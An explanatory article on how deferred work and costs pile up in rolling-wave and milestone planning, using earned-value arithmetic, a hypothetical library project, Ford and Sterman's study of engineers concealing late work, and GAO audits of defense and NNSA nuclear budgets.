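# Bow waves of deferred work in rolling-wave and milestone planning

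## What is a bow wave of deferred work?

In project management and public budgeting, a bow wave is work or cost that is repeatedly postponed and builds up beyond what later periods can absorb. The name comes from the ridge of water that a moving ship pushes ahead of itself. Planners and auditors of large US government programs often use the term, but the pattern can also occur in private and smaller projects.

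Suppose a county library plans to replace its catalogue software in a year, in four phases of three months. Phase one is for a new search page, phase two for transferring forty years of loan records, phase three for the staff's screens, and phase four for a month of training and two months of final testing. While building the search page, the team learns that the old records are in three incompatible formats and that the person who designed two of them has retired. It decides to build the staff screens in phase two and move the transfer to phase three. At the end of phase two, it postpones the transfer again, to phase four, and uses phase three for training and some improvements to the search page. The team has had finished work to show at every review, but phase four now contains three months of transfer and two months of testing that can't begin until the records are in place. That is five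 months of work in a three-month phase, and it assumes the transfer will take three months, an estimate made before anyone had opened the files.

Everyone in this story may have acted in good faith. The library planned its near-term work in detail and its later work loosely, as the professional guides recommend.

### Planning in waves

In rolling-wave planning, planners work out near-term tasks in detail, sketch later work coarsely, and add detail as that work approaches. A standard account is *Rolling Wave Planning*, part of the *Schedule Assessment Guide* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. Detailed tasks typically last 4 to 8 weeks and cover the next 6 to 12 months, since people often find it difficult to forecast detailed work beyond 9 to 12 months. GAO leaves the length of the detailed period to the program's managers, who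 should consider size, risk and complexity, and some schedules have only two or three months of detail.

A work package is a near-term piece of work with its own budget and an agreed way to measure progress. GAO's *EVM Process*, from the agency's guide to cost estimating, gives its typical length as 4 to 6 weeks, a little shorter than the scheduling guide's figure for detailed tasks. A planning package is a later piece of work with a budget and rough dates but no detailed tasks yet. It may appear in the schedule as one line that stands for several months of effort, generic work by one trade, or even a whole future phase or contract.

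Teams keep turning planning packages into detailed tasks throughout the life of a program. The *Planning & Scheduling Excellence Guide (PASEG)* (2022), from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a US trade body, gives a small example. A program plans its first three months in detail and leaves the rest in a planning package. To keep three months of detail ahead of it, the team then writes detailed tasks for the next stretch of that package and puts the remaining time and budget into a new, smaller planning package. This matters for bow waves because each time the team plans another stretch, it decides which work to detail and which to leave in the planning package, and it can legitimately leave a hard piece there more than once.

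GAO advises planning each wave in detail up to a milestone, a dated event such as a design review, a test or a delivery, rather than for an arbitrary interval such as six months. A milestone has no duration and marks a point at which people can judge the program's progress. The advice makes sense because a design review often settles what the next phase has to do. As a side effect, detailed planning tends to stop where progress is inspected, so work just beyond the milestone is both coarsely planned and outside the immediate inspection.

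The baseline is the approved plan of work, dates and budget against which managers measure progress. Planners give budgets to planning packages as well as to work packages, so the baseline contains the cost of the whole program from the start. It therefore includes work that has been planned only coarsely. The library's record transfer, for example, had a line, dates and a budget in every version of the plan.

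### Earned value and the forecast of final cost

Large programs compare progress with the baseline using earned value, which is the budgeted cost of the work completed so far, regardless of what that work actually cost. Before a work package starts, its managers choose how it will earn credit. They may credit half its budget when the work begins and half when it ends, assign a weight to each of several intermediate milestones, or measure physical progress, such as the length of cable laid.

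GAO's *What EVM Is* (EVM is earned value management) has a convenient example. A contract calls for 4 miles of railroad track in 4 weeks for $4 million. After 3 weeks the builders have spent $2 million and laid 1 mile. At an even pace the plan called for 3 miles by then, with a budget of $3 million. The four basic figures follow:

- **Earned value**, the budget for the work done: 1 mile × $1 million a mile = $1 million.
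- **Schedule performance index (SPI)**, earned value divided by the budget of the work planned to date: $1 million ÷ $3 million = 0.33.
- **Cost performance index (CPI)**, earned value divided by actual cost to date: $1 million ÷ $2 million = 0.5.
- **Forecast of final cost**, total budget divided by CPI: $4 million ÷ 0.5 = $8 million.

An SPI below 1 means that the work is behind plan, and a CPI below 1 means that it is over budget. Someone who looked only at spending would have thought the railroad was under budget, because it had spent $2 million when the plan allowed $3 million. GAO reaches the same $8 million using the cost so far of $2 million per mile, and uses the same reasoning to put the finish at 12 weeks.

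The Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions* describe an estimate of final cost as the actual cost so far plus the estimated cost of the remaining work. For the railroad, that is $2 million plus $6 million for three more miles. Dividing the total budget by CPI gives the same $8 million only because it assumes the remaining work will be done as efficiently as the finished work. That assumption is reasonable for track, since one mile is much like the next, but not for the library, because how efficiently the team built a search page is very weak evidence of how efficiently it will reconcile three formats of old records.

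The indices cannot provide the evidence later either, as long as the transfer is planned only coarsely. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a program cannot claim any performance against a planning package. The package contains no tasks to complete, so it earns nothing. If the library finishes its search page on time and on budget, SPI and CPI both equal 1 at the end of phase one and the forecast equals the original budget, whatever is in the record files. Managers can inflate such figures, for example by setting generous budgets for early tasks, but here the figures look fine even without that.

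### Bow waves in schedules and in budgets

People use "bow wave" for two related things, and the difference matters for what counts as evidence of one.

A schedule bow wave is a buildup of unfinished tasks, which NDIA says "occurs when tasks continually slip into the future." If the slipping continues, some status period (the interval between two schedule updates, often a month) may have more tasks forecast for completion than the team can finish. NDIA suggests comparing the number of tasks the program has been completing each month with the number it now expects to complete in each future month. If the library's team has been finishing ten tasks a month, it now has to finish nearly seventeen a month to complete the fifty in its three-month last phase. A bow wave requires repeated slippage and a total that exceeds the team's capacity, so a single late task that fits into a later month doesn't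 qualify.

In a budget, a bow wave is a buildup of costs. Trimble (2018), in GAO testimony to a House subcommittee titled *Continued Actions Needed to Modernize Nuclear Infrastructure and Address Management Challenges*, gave the agency's definition of a bow wave as "an increase in future years' estimated budget needs" that arises when agencies take on more programs than their resources can support. He said bow waves form when agencies defer costs beyond their programming periods, the years for which they are drawing up a budget.

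His example was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA draws up a detailed budget for five years and publishes rougher estimates for the years after that. Only the five-year figures have to fit within the President's overall budget, so an agency can put costs it has no room for in the later years. In the plan for fiscal year 2017, estimated needs rose from $10.5 billion in 2021, the last of the five years, to $11.3 billion in 2022, an increase Trimble gave as about 7 percent. After 2022, the estimates rise by less than 2 percent a year.

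The sequence of plans is better evidence than a single 7 percent step, since budgets do go up. The five-year period in the fiscal year 2014 plan ended in 2018, and the plan's estimate jumped by about 13 percent in 2019, to $10.5 billion. In the 2017 plan, the estimate for 2019 was down to $9.9 billion and the jump had moved to 2022. All four plans from 2014 to 2017 put the rise immediately after their own fifth year, so each new plan moved it later and kept it outside the five-year period.

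Postponed costs can also come due soon enough to compete with current ones, as they did at the Coast Guard. In 2018 GAO described the service as having a bow wave of *near-term* unfunded acquisitions, built up over years when its investment plan did not show decision makers which purchases were taking on more risk to free money for others. By 2024 GAO was still describing the same buildup, and the planned cost of the service's major acquisitions had grown by $8.2 billion since 2018.

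A program can have either kind of wave without the other. The library may have all the money it needs for phase four but too few months, while an agency may have staff ready but no appropriation. Still, each wave makes the other worse, since unfunded work does not get done and its tasks slip. Trimble warned that deferring work can raise both cost and schedule risk and leave programs with a backlog that grows too large for future years to accommodate.

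### Not knowing yet, and putting off

Coarse planning is the right approach when planners know little about later work, so it is not itself the problem. NDIA supports it partly because detailed plans waste time and money when nobody can define the details clearly, particularly if the customer is likely to change the requirements. GAO adds that more detail does not necessarily make a plan more accurate, and that planners who detail ill-defined work too soon will have to revise the plan constantly. If the library had written forty tasks for the record transfer before looking at the records, it would have had to discard most of those tasks.

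This justification applies only where planners lack the knowledge to add detail. The Department of Defense defines a planning package as future work that planners cannot yet plan in detail. Similarly, GAO concludes that if part of the distant work is already well defined, its detail should go into the schedule as soon as possible. Planners who use a coarse package for work they already know to be hard or unfunded are deferring that work.

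The unfunded case is easier to recognize because the shortfall can be measured. GAO's *Action Needed to Address Affordability of Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2017) compared NNSA's budget estimates with what the agency said its programs needed. For fiscal years 2018 through 2021, the budgets of some modernization programs were more than $5 billion below the funding NNSA had identified as necessary. For one warhead refurbishment, the W80-4, even the low end of NNSA's cost range for 2017 exceeded the budget by about $26.9 million. GAO concluded that NNSA might have to defer some of the work if these needs went unmet. The gap could not be attributed to a lack of information about the future, since both figures were NNSA's.

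The distinction is less clear when the work is hard. At the end of phase one, the library team knows that the transfer will be difficult but not which tasks it will involve, so the team is deferring hard work that it also doesn't know enough to plan in detail. It can honestly leave the package coarse, but keeping the estimate at three months is dishonest, or at least someone should explain why a discovery that alarmed the team didn't change it. Whether the package's dates and budget have moved with what the team has learned is therefore a better test of sound practice than the amount of detail. This fits NDIA's guidance that even a package without detailed tasks should have a realistic duration, which planners should not shorten to protect an end date.

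Deferring work can also delay learning about it, because rolling-wave planning relies on the team learning more as the work comes nearer. If the team postpones the transfer by three months every three months, the transfer never comes nearer, and opening the files and writing the tasks are postponed with it. Ignorance that was normal at the start can therefore last for most of the project.

The schedule shows none of this. The library would write "Transfer loan records, three months, $90,000" whether nobody had yet looked at the files or the team had looked and decided to do something else first. In both cases, the chart has the same single bar, the budget is the same, and there is no progress to measure. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer would have to find out what the team already knew when it last moved the dates.

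## How can reports stay healthy while hard work moves later?

The library's SPI and CPI both stayed at 1 through phase one, although nobody had tried to make them look good. Managers of a large contract have more to gain from good figures and more ways to get them. They decide the order of the work, how to divide the budget among packages, when to revise that division, and often what counts as meeting a milestone. Any of these decisions can keep the reports healthy while hard work moves later, but it can also be sensible, and the monthly figures may look the same either way.

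### Doing the easy work first

A hypothetical program has a budget of 100, with 40 for the easy work and 60 for the hard work. The easy work will cost 40 and the hard work will cost 90, so the program will cost 130, though nobody knows that yet. Its managers look at the figures when the team has earned 40.

If the team has done all the easy work and none of the hard work, it has spent 40. CPI is 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00, and the forecast of final cost is 100 ÷ 1.00 = 100. If the team has instead worked on both in proportion, it has finished 16 of the easy work and 24 of the hard work, at an actual cost of 16 + 36 = 52. CPI is 40 ÷ 52 = 0.77, and the forecast is 130, which is the true final cost. If the team started with the hard work, it has spent 60 to earn 40, and the forecast is 150. Only the order of the work differs between the three cases.

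Government analysts use the same arithmetic. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *Earned Value Management System (EVMS) Program Analysis Pamphlet (PAP)* (2012), written for the agency's own specialists, treats the CPI forecast as usually the optimistic end of a range. For the pessimistic end, analysts divide the remaining budget by the product of CPI and SPI, then add the cost so far. If the easy-first program is on schedule, SPI is 1.00 and both ends of the range are 100. The formulas are supposed to be most accurate when a program is between 15 and 95 percent complete, and this one is 40 percent complete.

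DCMA wants its analysts to go beyond the formulas, reviewing the contractor's estimate element by element and adjusting whatever looks unreasonable. An analyst who did this well would arrive at about 130. But under the pamphlet's guidance, a result outside the formula range is a flag, so she would have to double-check her adjustments and make sure she had documented them. The precaution is reasonable, though here she would have to justify an estimate that is correct.

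Nor does the forecast correct itself quickly once the hard work begins. CPI is cumulative, so the good early figures stay in the average until the end:

| Budget earned | Actual cost | CPI | Forecast of final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 55 | 62.5 | 0.88 | 114 |
| 70 | 85 | 0.82 | 121 |
| 85 | 107.5 | 0.79 | 126 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.77 | 130 |

In the fourth row, the program has spent more than its whole budget, a quarter of the hard work remains, and the forecast is still too low.

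SPI may not reveal the delay either. Suppose the baseline called for the proportional mix, but the team did the easy work instead. It planned to earn 40 and has earned 40, so SPI is 1.00, although 24 units of hard work that should be finished have not begun. SPI adds up budgets regardless of which tasks earned them, so 24 units of easy work done early offset 24 units of hard work running late. DCMA warns its analysts against treating the schedule variance (earned value minus the budget of the work planned to date) as proof that a program is ahead or behind, and tells them to examine the schedule itself. GAO's *Analyze Performance* adds that analysts should check whether late tasks are leaving less time for the work that follows or "stacking" it toward the end of the program, so much that success may no longer be realistic.

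There are good reasons to do easy work first. The library can't load records into a catalogue that doesn't exist yet. GAO lists moving staff onto other tasks among the usual ways of coping with an unforeseen delay. A team that does this while waiting for a late part will have figures like those of a team that is avoiding the hard work. The order becomes suspicious when the team had everything it needed to start the hard work but did easier work instead.

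### Front-loading

Front-loading, unlike easy-first ordering, changes the packages' budgets. Planners make the start of a program look affordable by budgeting early work generously or by understating the cost of later work. The Department of Defense's list of earned value definitions doesn't include front-loading or rubber baselining, so the fuller descriptions come from consultants.

Suppose the contractor in the example had divided the 100 evenly between the easy work and the hard work. The easy work still costs 40 but now earns 50. CPI is 1.25 and the forecast is 80, so a customer might expect to save 20. Then the hard work earns 50 but costs 90, and the program finishes at 130 as before. *Assessing the Impact of Front Loading on the CPI and EAC*, by the earned value consultancy Humphreys & Associates, describes this pattern. The indices look extremely favorable for a time, then deteriorate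 until the true performance becomes evident late in the project.

Humphreys & Associates think the practice is usually intentional, but they also list other causes. One is that bidders are much less sure about distant tasks than near ones. Another is that the customer negotiates the price down without removing any work, and the contractor cuts the later budgets to keep the near-term ones adequate. If the bid was 110 and the deal was 100, the contractor has to cut 10 from some budget, and teams about to start work will object more than teams that haven't been hired yet. The contractor has hidden nothing from the customer, who took part in the negotiation, but the later work is still underfunded by 10.

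GAO gives more weight to the innocent explanation. It reports that, in the Department of Defense's experience, all contracts are front-loaded to some degree, simply because planners know more about near-term work. This judgment comes from practice in analyzing contracts and has no figures attached, so a reviewer can't use it to decide how much front-loading is too much.

GAO also says that early performance tends to predict later performance, because early budgets are more likely to be achievable than later ones. If a program overruns these easier budgets, it will probably do worse on the rest, but if it meets them, the customer has learned little about whether it can meet the harder ones. A CPI of 0.77 at 40 percent complete is therefore better evidence of later performance than a CPI of 1.00 at the same point. National budgets can be front-loaded too, but the effect on the indices is easier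 to trace within a contract.

### Rubber baselining

Front-loaded budgets are lopsided from the start, whereas in rubber baselining managers change the budgets once the figures turn bad. Humphreys & Associates' *What is a Rubber Baseline?* dates the term to the 1970s, when it covered two maneuvers. "Surfing" was pulling budget forward from future work to hide a cost overrun for a while. "Snowplowing" was moving the baseline along with the slipping schedule so that no delay appeared. In its narrower sense, rubber baselining means only surfing, which moves budget from later packages to current ones without moving the work.

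Suppose a finished near-term work package with a budget of 40 has cost 50. CPI is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, and the forecast for the whole program, which has a budget of 100, is 125. The manager then moves 10 of budget from a later package to the finished one. The finished package now has a budget of 50, so it has earned 50. CPI is 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00, and the forecast is back to 100. The total budget is still 100, so someone who checks only the total will find nothing wrong.

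The transfer also defeats a check that analysts use on contractors' forecasts. The to-complete performance index divides the budget for the remaining work by the money left to pay for it. If the contractor still forecast a total cost of 100 before the transfer, the index was 60 ÷ 50 = 1.20. The contractor was promising $1.20 of work for every dollar, after delivering 80 cents' worth so far. GAO's rule of thumb is that a forecast is too optimistic if this index exceeds CPI by more than 5 percentage points, so an analyst would have challenged it. After the transfer, the forecast passes because the index is 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00, the same as CPI.

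The later work has now lost a sixth of its budget. If it costs the 60 planners first expected, the program will finish at 110, and the overrun will appear in a package whose manager may have had no part in causing it. That manager can also borrow from an even later package. Each transfer makes the current report look right but creates a bow wave in the program's accounts by passing a larger shortfall to fewer remaining packages.

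Snowplowing affects dates in the way surfing affects costs. At the end of phase two, the library has not transferred its records. If the transfer stays in phase two of the baseline, the planned work to date includes $90,000 that the team hasn't earned, and SPI falls. If the team moves the transfer to phase three of the baseline, the planned work to date no longer includes it, and SPI returns to 1. Humphreys & Associates objects to moving the baseline. When work slips, the forecast for the remaining work should move and the baseline should stay put, since the difference between them is the delay.

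Several rules make this harder. The clearest is that the budget, earned value and actual cost of past work must stay together, which GAO's *Other Benefits of EVM* gives as advice from experts the agency consulted. In the example, the near-term work would permanently keep its budget of 40, its cost of 50 and its overrun of 10.

Other rules limit when budgets can change. In *Glossary Integrated Project/Program Management (IP2M) Maturity and Environment Total Risk Rating (METRR)*, Gibson, El Asmar and colleagues (2022) define a freeze period that covers at least the current accounting period, typically a month, and the next one. Contractors have little freedom during the freeze to adjust the budget for work that is due to begin. This makes it hard to add budget to a package in the month it overruns, but a manager who foresees the overrun three months ahead has more freedom to do so.

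The rules can't forbid all budget transfers, because programs need to replan. NDIA's *Master Definitions List for IPMD Guides* (2022) allows contractors to reallocate budget for *remaining* effort, provided that the total stays within the contract's budget and no contract milestone moves. The transfer of 10 would meet both conditions, but it is still improper because it changes the budget for work already done and moves the 10 without moving any tasks. Reviewers therefore have to check the work as well as the money to tell legitimate replanning from rubber baselining.

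If a manager could add management reserve to an overspent package, the overrun would disappear from the report, just as it does with surfing. Management reserve is the part of the total budget that a program holds outside the baseline for unplanned work within its scope. To protect the integrity of the budget, the Department of Energy's *Establishment and Usage of Management Reserve* (2024) limits what the reserve can be used for and gives examples of allowable and unallowable uses.

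Programs that need more budget can get it openly. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* describes a formal procedure that adds budget beyond the contract's negotiated cost for work in progress and future work. NDIA notes that the customer typically has to approve it, and that the overrun is the amount by which the new total exceeds the contract's budget. In the example, the total would visibly rise from 100 to 110. This procedure can still erase the record of past performance, because most programs that use it also eliminate their existing variances. GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process* includes the option of keeping all of them and adding budget only for future work. GAO thinks such a reset should rarely be necessary, and that a program that keeps needing one may not understand its scope or may lack discipline.

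A manager who moves the 10 may be acting honestly. Quite possibly she thinks of a budget as money, and covers a shortfall in one account with what another can spare for now, as she would at home. GAO's experts had to explain that a budget in earned value is a plan and not the same thing as funding. She may also have brought some of the later tasks forward, in which case their budget should come with them. Budget can also properly leave later packages that seem to have too much. If current work keeps costing less than planned, GAO says, similar future work may be over-budgeted, and managers can recall the excess into reserve. Humphreys & Associates have seen enough budget moved for neither of these reasons to say that the end result was never good. Their best-known example is the Navy's A-12 program, which was canceled.

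### Narrowing what a milestone requires

Managers can also change what counts as done without changing the order of work or the budgets. In the Department of Defense's scheme, a program's master plan is a list of events. Each event requires specific accomplishments, and each accomplishment has criteria that the program must meet to complete it. Managers are tempted to rewrite the criteria when an event's date is close and the program can't meet one of them.

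Suppose the library's team earns the whole $90,000 for the record transfer when it reaches the milestone "loan records transferred." It has spent $90,000 and moved one of the three formats. If the formats are about equal in size, the team has done $30,000 of work, and CPI for the package is 0.33. The team then rewrites the milestone as "transfer process demonstrated on live records," which it has done, and claims the full $90,000. CPI is now 1.00 and the package closes. Two formats are still in the old system, with no budget left to move them and no place in the schedule unless somebody writes a new package.

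In one respect, narrowing a milestone does more damage than rubber baselining, which leaves the work in the plan but with too little money. A narrowed milestone can remove the work from the plan entirely, and the work may return only when a later task fails without it. The library would probably discover the missing work in final testing.

Still, criteria written a year in advance are sometimes wrong. The library might discover that the two older formats contain only loans that ended decades ago and that nobody needs them. It could then drop them, and the narrower milestone would describe a smaller job. Similarly, a design review might have required a test result that no longer bears on the design. Planners can tell whether work has been removed or only postponed by checking what happened to the dropped item. If the customer has agreed to do without it, the scope has shrunk and the budget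 should shrink too. If somebody will still have to do it later, the project has taken credit for work that isn't done. A report written to the new criterion can't distinguish the two cases, because it shows the milestone as met in both.

### Rework that already counts as finished

Work reported as complete also often contains errors that nobody has noticed. In *The rework cycle*, Kenneth Cooper, a consultant at Pugh-Roberts Associates, describes how this happens. He wanted project managers to track the quality of the work as well as the amount. In his cycle, people work through a stock of tasks and do some of them correctly. The rest contain unnoticed errors and form a pool of undiscovered rework that looks just like finished work. When a later test or a puzzled colleague exposes an error, the task goes back into the stock, and the second attempt can go wrong as well.

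Suppose a program has 100 tasks and people do 80 percent of them correctly at each attempt. After the first pass, the team reports the program 100 percent complete, but 20 tasks are wrong. The second pass fixes 16 and leaves 4, and so on. By the end, the team has done 125 tasks' worth of work. If only half the tasks were done correctly at each attempt, it would have done 200. The baseline usually has a budget for 100, because each package earns its full credit when the team first declares it finished. The repairs then come late and add cost but no earned value.

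Writing for the Project Management Institute (PMI), Cooper granted that earned value is a highly disciplined method if people use it truthfully. But he considered it inadequate for complex development projects because it treats a project as a set of separate tasks and leaves out rework. GAO's partial remedy is to include expected rework as a separate package. That works for ordinary revision, such as retesting after a design change, but it doesn't show how much undiscovered rework a program has at any moment. The rework cycle can't show that either without an estimate of how often people get things right.

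The rework cycle needs no villain. A program can accumulate a large bow wave of repairs with everybody reporting what they honestly believe.

### The liars' club

In *The Liar's Club*, Ford and Sterman (2003) studied what happens when people know that work is late but conceal it. The title was the nickname for project team leaders' weekly meetings at a major defense contractor. Each leader hid that his own subsystem was late and hoped that somebody else would have to admit a problem first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, and he could catch up without taking the blame.

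David Ford, an engineer, and John Sterman, a management scholar, collected accounts like this from several companies. At an electronics firm, engineers delayed revealing problems because each admission triggered a time-consuming procedure for documenting changes. A manager at a carmaker said it was a rule of engineering culture not to tell anyone about a problem until you have the solution. These accounts show that concealment happens in competent organizations and that people there regard it as normal. We can't tell from them how common it is, because the researchers drew on companies they happened to know.

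The researchers also had progress data from two chip-development projects at a semiconductor maker, which they called Python and Rattlesnake. Python was due in week 39. It kept close to its plan through week 20 and was 73 percent complete at the deadline. Its pace then fell from 1.8 to 0.9 percent a week, and it finished in week 69. Rattlesnake was due in week 34, was reported to be 79 percent complete at that point, and finished in week 81. Ford and Sterman call this the "90% syndrome," after projects that get to about 90 percent on the original schedule, stall, and take roughly twice as long as planned.

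They used a simulation, which Ford and Sterman (2003) describe in a companion paper, to find out how much concealment might contribute. Phases such as product definition, design and prototype testing pass work to one another and send errors back. When people in a phase find a task that needs rework, they either acknowledge it or conceal it, and a concealed task goes forward as approved work. The final test phase is assumed to catch everything that testing can reveal, which the researchers admit is generous, but testing can't reveal some mistakes in the product definition. Concealment in the model delays repairs and leaves more product-definition errors undiscovered when the project ends, though it doesn't make anyone's work worse.

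They fitted the model to Python by assuming that the earlier phases concealed half of the rework they discovered. Then they ran it with no concealment and with complete concealment. With complete concealment:

- the project looked further along for most of the original 39 weeks, and later went through a 10-week stretch in which reported completion fell as testing exposed the errors;
- it finished 38 weeks late, which was 15 weeks later than with no concealment;
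- total effort came to 200 percent of the project's scope, compared with 134 percent;
- errors in the finished product came to 6.8 percent of scope, compared with less than 1 percent.

In the second of these results, if concealment accounts for 15 weeks of the 38-week delay, the fully honest project was still 23 weeks late. Most of the simulated delay comes from the ordinary rework cycle in a project with overlapping phases, because the schedule allowed too little time for it.

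Overlap and concealment also make each other worse. When the researchers increased the overlap between phases by half, the project without concealment finished almost 30 weeks sooner, but the project with it finished only 11 weeks sooner, because more people had built on the bad work by the time anyone admitted to it.

The 50 percent figure is an estimate chosen to make the model match one project. The authors say their fieldwork suggests the true rate is often higher, but nobody measured it. The runs at 0 and 100 percent are hypothetical. The simulation can therefore show that concealment is *sufficient* to produce early progress followed by a long stall, and roughly how much harm it would do in a project like Python. It can't show that concealment delayed Python, because honest ignorance produces a milder version of the same curve.

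Ford and Sterman explain the club's persistence as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. The players are engineering groups, and they cooperate by keeping quiet about each other's problems. A group that exposes another's problems gains time for its own repairs and leaves the other to take the blame. If every group reveals everything, the schedule slips and management is angry with them all. The groups meet every week and expect to work together on the next project, and repeated games of this kind tend to favor cooperation. Such cooperation is usually good, but here it keeps problems hidden and harms the company.

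This can also happen innocently. An engineer finds a fault on Tuesday, expects to fix it by Friday, and sees no reason to alarm everyone at Wednesday's meeting. Often he will be right. If he is wrong, reporting the fault the following week also means explaining why he didn't mention it sooner, so it is easier to stay silent the second time.

Some engineers who sat in those meetings speed up the schedules and press their teams harder once they become managers, instead of ending the meetings. A manager at a carmaker remembered an executive engineer who held what he called "fighting meetings," where he told everybody they were behind and failing and threatened to shut down the whole division.

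## What do defense budgets show about postponed costs?

Unlike the team leaders in the liars' club, who had to keep quiet about late work, officials who postpone costs in the US defense budget publish their plans. An analyst can therefore compare one year's plan with the next and see which costs have moved.

### Why year six is easier than year five

The Pentagon's Future Years Defense Program (FYDP) contains the budget request for the coming fiscal year and estimates for the four years after it. The five-year budget of NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, follows the same pattern. Congress appropriates most of the money a year at a time, so the later estimates don't commit anyone to spending it. But the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, still has to approve NNSA's figures for all five years, though not the rougher ones after them.

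Suppose a program needs $1 billion that isn't in the budget. If its managers ask for the money in year four, somebody has to take it from another program that year, and that program's managers will object. If they put the cost in year six, it may appear in a long-range plan, but nobody has to decide yet what to give up for it. A year later, year six has become year five, and somebody has to make that decision unless the managers move the cost again.

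Even the first five years of a budget plan can rest on wishful assumptions. One Pentagon plan, drawn up while the law capped defense spending, assumed that Congress would let the department exceed the caps by $116 billion over five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Starting cheaply and spending quickly

In the early 1980s Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, compared the Defense Department's plans with the budgets that followed. He argued that the plans regularly assumed that budgets would grow and unit costs would fall. When neither happened, the department bought fewer weapons than it had planned and put off the rest.

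Spinney blamed incentives more than bad arithmetic. Officials who want a new weapon use front-loading to make it look cheap. They also spread the contracts over as many congressional districts as they can, a tactic he called political engineering. By the time the full cost is apparent, too many people depend on the program for Congress to cancel it easily.

A made-up example shows how the two practices work together. A service with $10 billion a year for new weapons starts ten programs that each need $500 million a year for development. The total is $5 billion a year, so the five-year plan stays within budget. From year six, each program needs $2 billion a year for production, which brings the total to $20 billion a year. All ten estimates may have been honest, but nobody had to add them up for year six. The service could cancel half the programs, but by then each has contractors and workers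 in dozens of districts, so it stretches all ten, buying fewer of each weapon per year and usually paying more for each one.

Comparing plans with budgets can show that the plans were too optimistic, but not that anyone made them so deliberately, because honest optimism would produce the same record.

Forty years later, auditors describe similar incentives. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee in June, the department has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands a program's business case. A business case is sound when the available technology, design knowledge, money and time are enough to produce the weapon. Officials award huge contracts and quickly obligate (legally commit) the money so that they don't lose it to another program. GAO says the department too often measures success by money spent instead of capability delivered.

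These programs rush to spend, but they put off finding out whether the weapon will work and what it will cost. The Navy, for example, exercised contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six frigates before finishing their basic and functional design. When costs have risen, programs have generally bought fewer weapons, lowered the performance they promised, and accepted deficient weapons years late.

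Delays also raise costs outside the program. While the Navy waits for new ships, it uses the old ones more heavily and often defers their maintenance, and it may later spend billions to extend their lives. One late program can therefore cause a second buildup of costs in the maintenance budget.

This account is plausible, but GAO draws it mostly from its own earlier reports and illustrates it with programs that went badly. GAO doesn't measure how much of the delay comes from the rush to obligate money and how much from difficult engineering. Its comparison with private companies, which release their largest sums only after validating a design, also favors the companies. In *Persistent Challenges Require New Iterative Approaches to Delivering Capability with Speed*, GAO's Shelby Oakley told Congress in 2025 that the agency had picked firms partly for their rankings, awards and financial success.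 We don't know how many unsuccessful firms managed their money the same way.

### How the nuclear wave arrived

In 2017, NNSA officials told GAO that repeatedly deferring costs past the fifth year of the agency's plans was necessary to protect higher priorities within the five years. For example, they had reduced spending on immature technologies, partly to pay for overdue maintenance. They had also moved four construction projects, at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and the Pantex plant, out of the five-year period. The previous year's budget had included about $193.8 million for those projects from 2017 through 2020.

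The officials also said that program managers who think they have too little money within the five years tend to look for it afterward, assuming the agency's budget will be larger by then. OMB's procedure makes this easier because it considers, among other things, whether a program can wait until after year five. That is a sensible question about any single program, but if enough programs can wait, they are all deferred to the same few years.

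There was little sign that the larger budgets would come. For 2022 through 2026, the first five years past the window, NNSA estimated that it would need $58.4 billion, while the President's budget projected $55.5 billion. NNSA still called its plans generally affordable, partly because its low-end estimate was $54.4 billion. To fit the projected budget, its programs' combined costs would have to be near the bottom of their estimated range, which GAO thought optimistic. The B61-12 bomb refurbishment alone might cost $200 million to $2.6 billion more than the plan allowed.

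The increase came a year earlier than the 2017 plan had projected, and it was much larger. For fiscal year 2021, the administration requested $15.6 billion for NNSA's modernization work, 25 percent more than the $12.5 billion Congress had provided for 2020. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2020) said that the request "suggests that the bow wave has arrived." Congress then approved a 23 percent increase, and GAO's *NNSA Should Use Portfolio Management Leading Practices to Support Modernization Efforts* (2021) repeated the judgment.

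The 2020 report also compared successive budgets' estimates for the same five years. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and italics mark years that were beyond the five-year window when NNSA made the estimate. The budget for 2018 had no comparable estimate.

| Budget for | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.5 | *11.3* | *11.5* | *11.7* | *11.9* | 56.9 |
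| 2019 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 12.9 | *13.0* | *13.2* | 64.1 |
| 2020 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 13.4 | *13.8* | 66.1 |
| 2021 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The jump in costs after year five was 7 percent in the 2017 budget, less than 1 percent in the 2019 budget, and 3 percent in the 2020 budget. The estimate for the same period then rose by $15 billion in a single year, although the smaller jumps alone would have suggested that the bow wave had nearly gone.

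NNSA officials told GAO that in earlier years they had commonly taken the previous budget and added inflation, but that for 2021 they made a concerted effort to work out what the programs needed. Adding inflation makes a budget rise smoothly whatever the work will cost, so a smooth rise is poor evidence that no costs are piling up.

GAO called the increase a bow wave because most of it paid for work already planned or under way before a 2018 nuclear policy review added new requirements. For example, all but $31 million of a $248.9 million increase for one group of construction projects was for projects that should have started construction in 2018 or earlier.

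But NNSA may have requested more money for existing work because it had put the work off or because it had estimated the cost too low. Officials said they now understood their programs' costs more precisely, so some of the increase probably came from low estimates, but GAO didn't separate the two causes. Some of the increase came instead from a warhead program that NNSA resumed after the policy review, a year sooner than planned. The 2021 request for that program was about $178 million above the earlier estimate.

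To make room for the increase, defense officials found about $1.6 billion by cutting submarine purchases and building upkeep. The budget requested one Virginia-class submarine instead of two. The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion less for cleaning up old weapons sites than it had received the year before. Congress could change these proposals. The sites will still need cleaning eventually and the buildings will still need repairs, so the budget proposed to pay for some postponed costs partly by postponing others.

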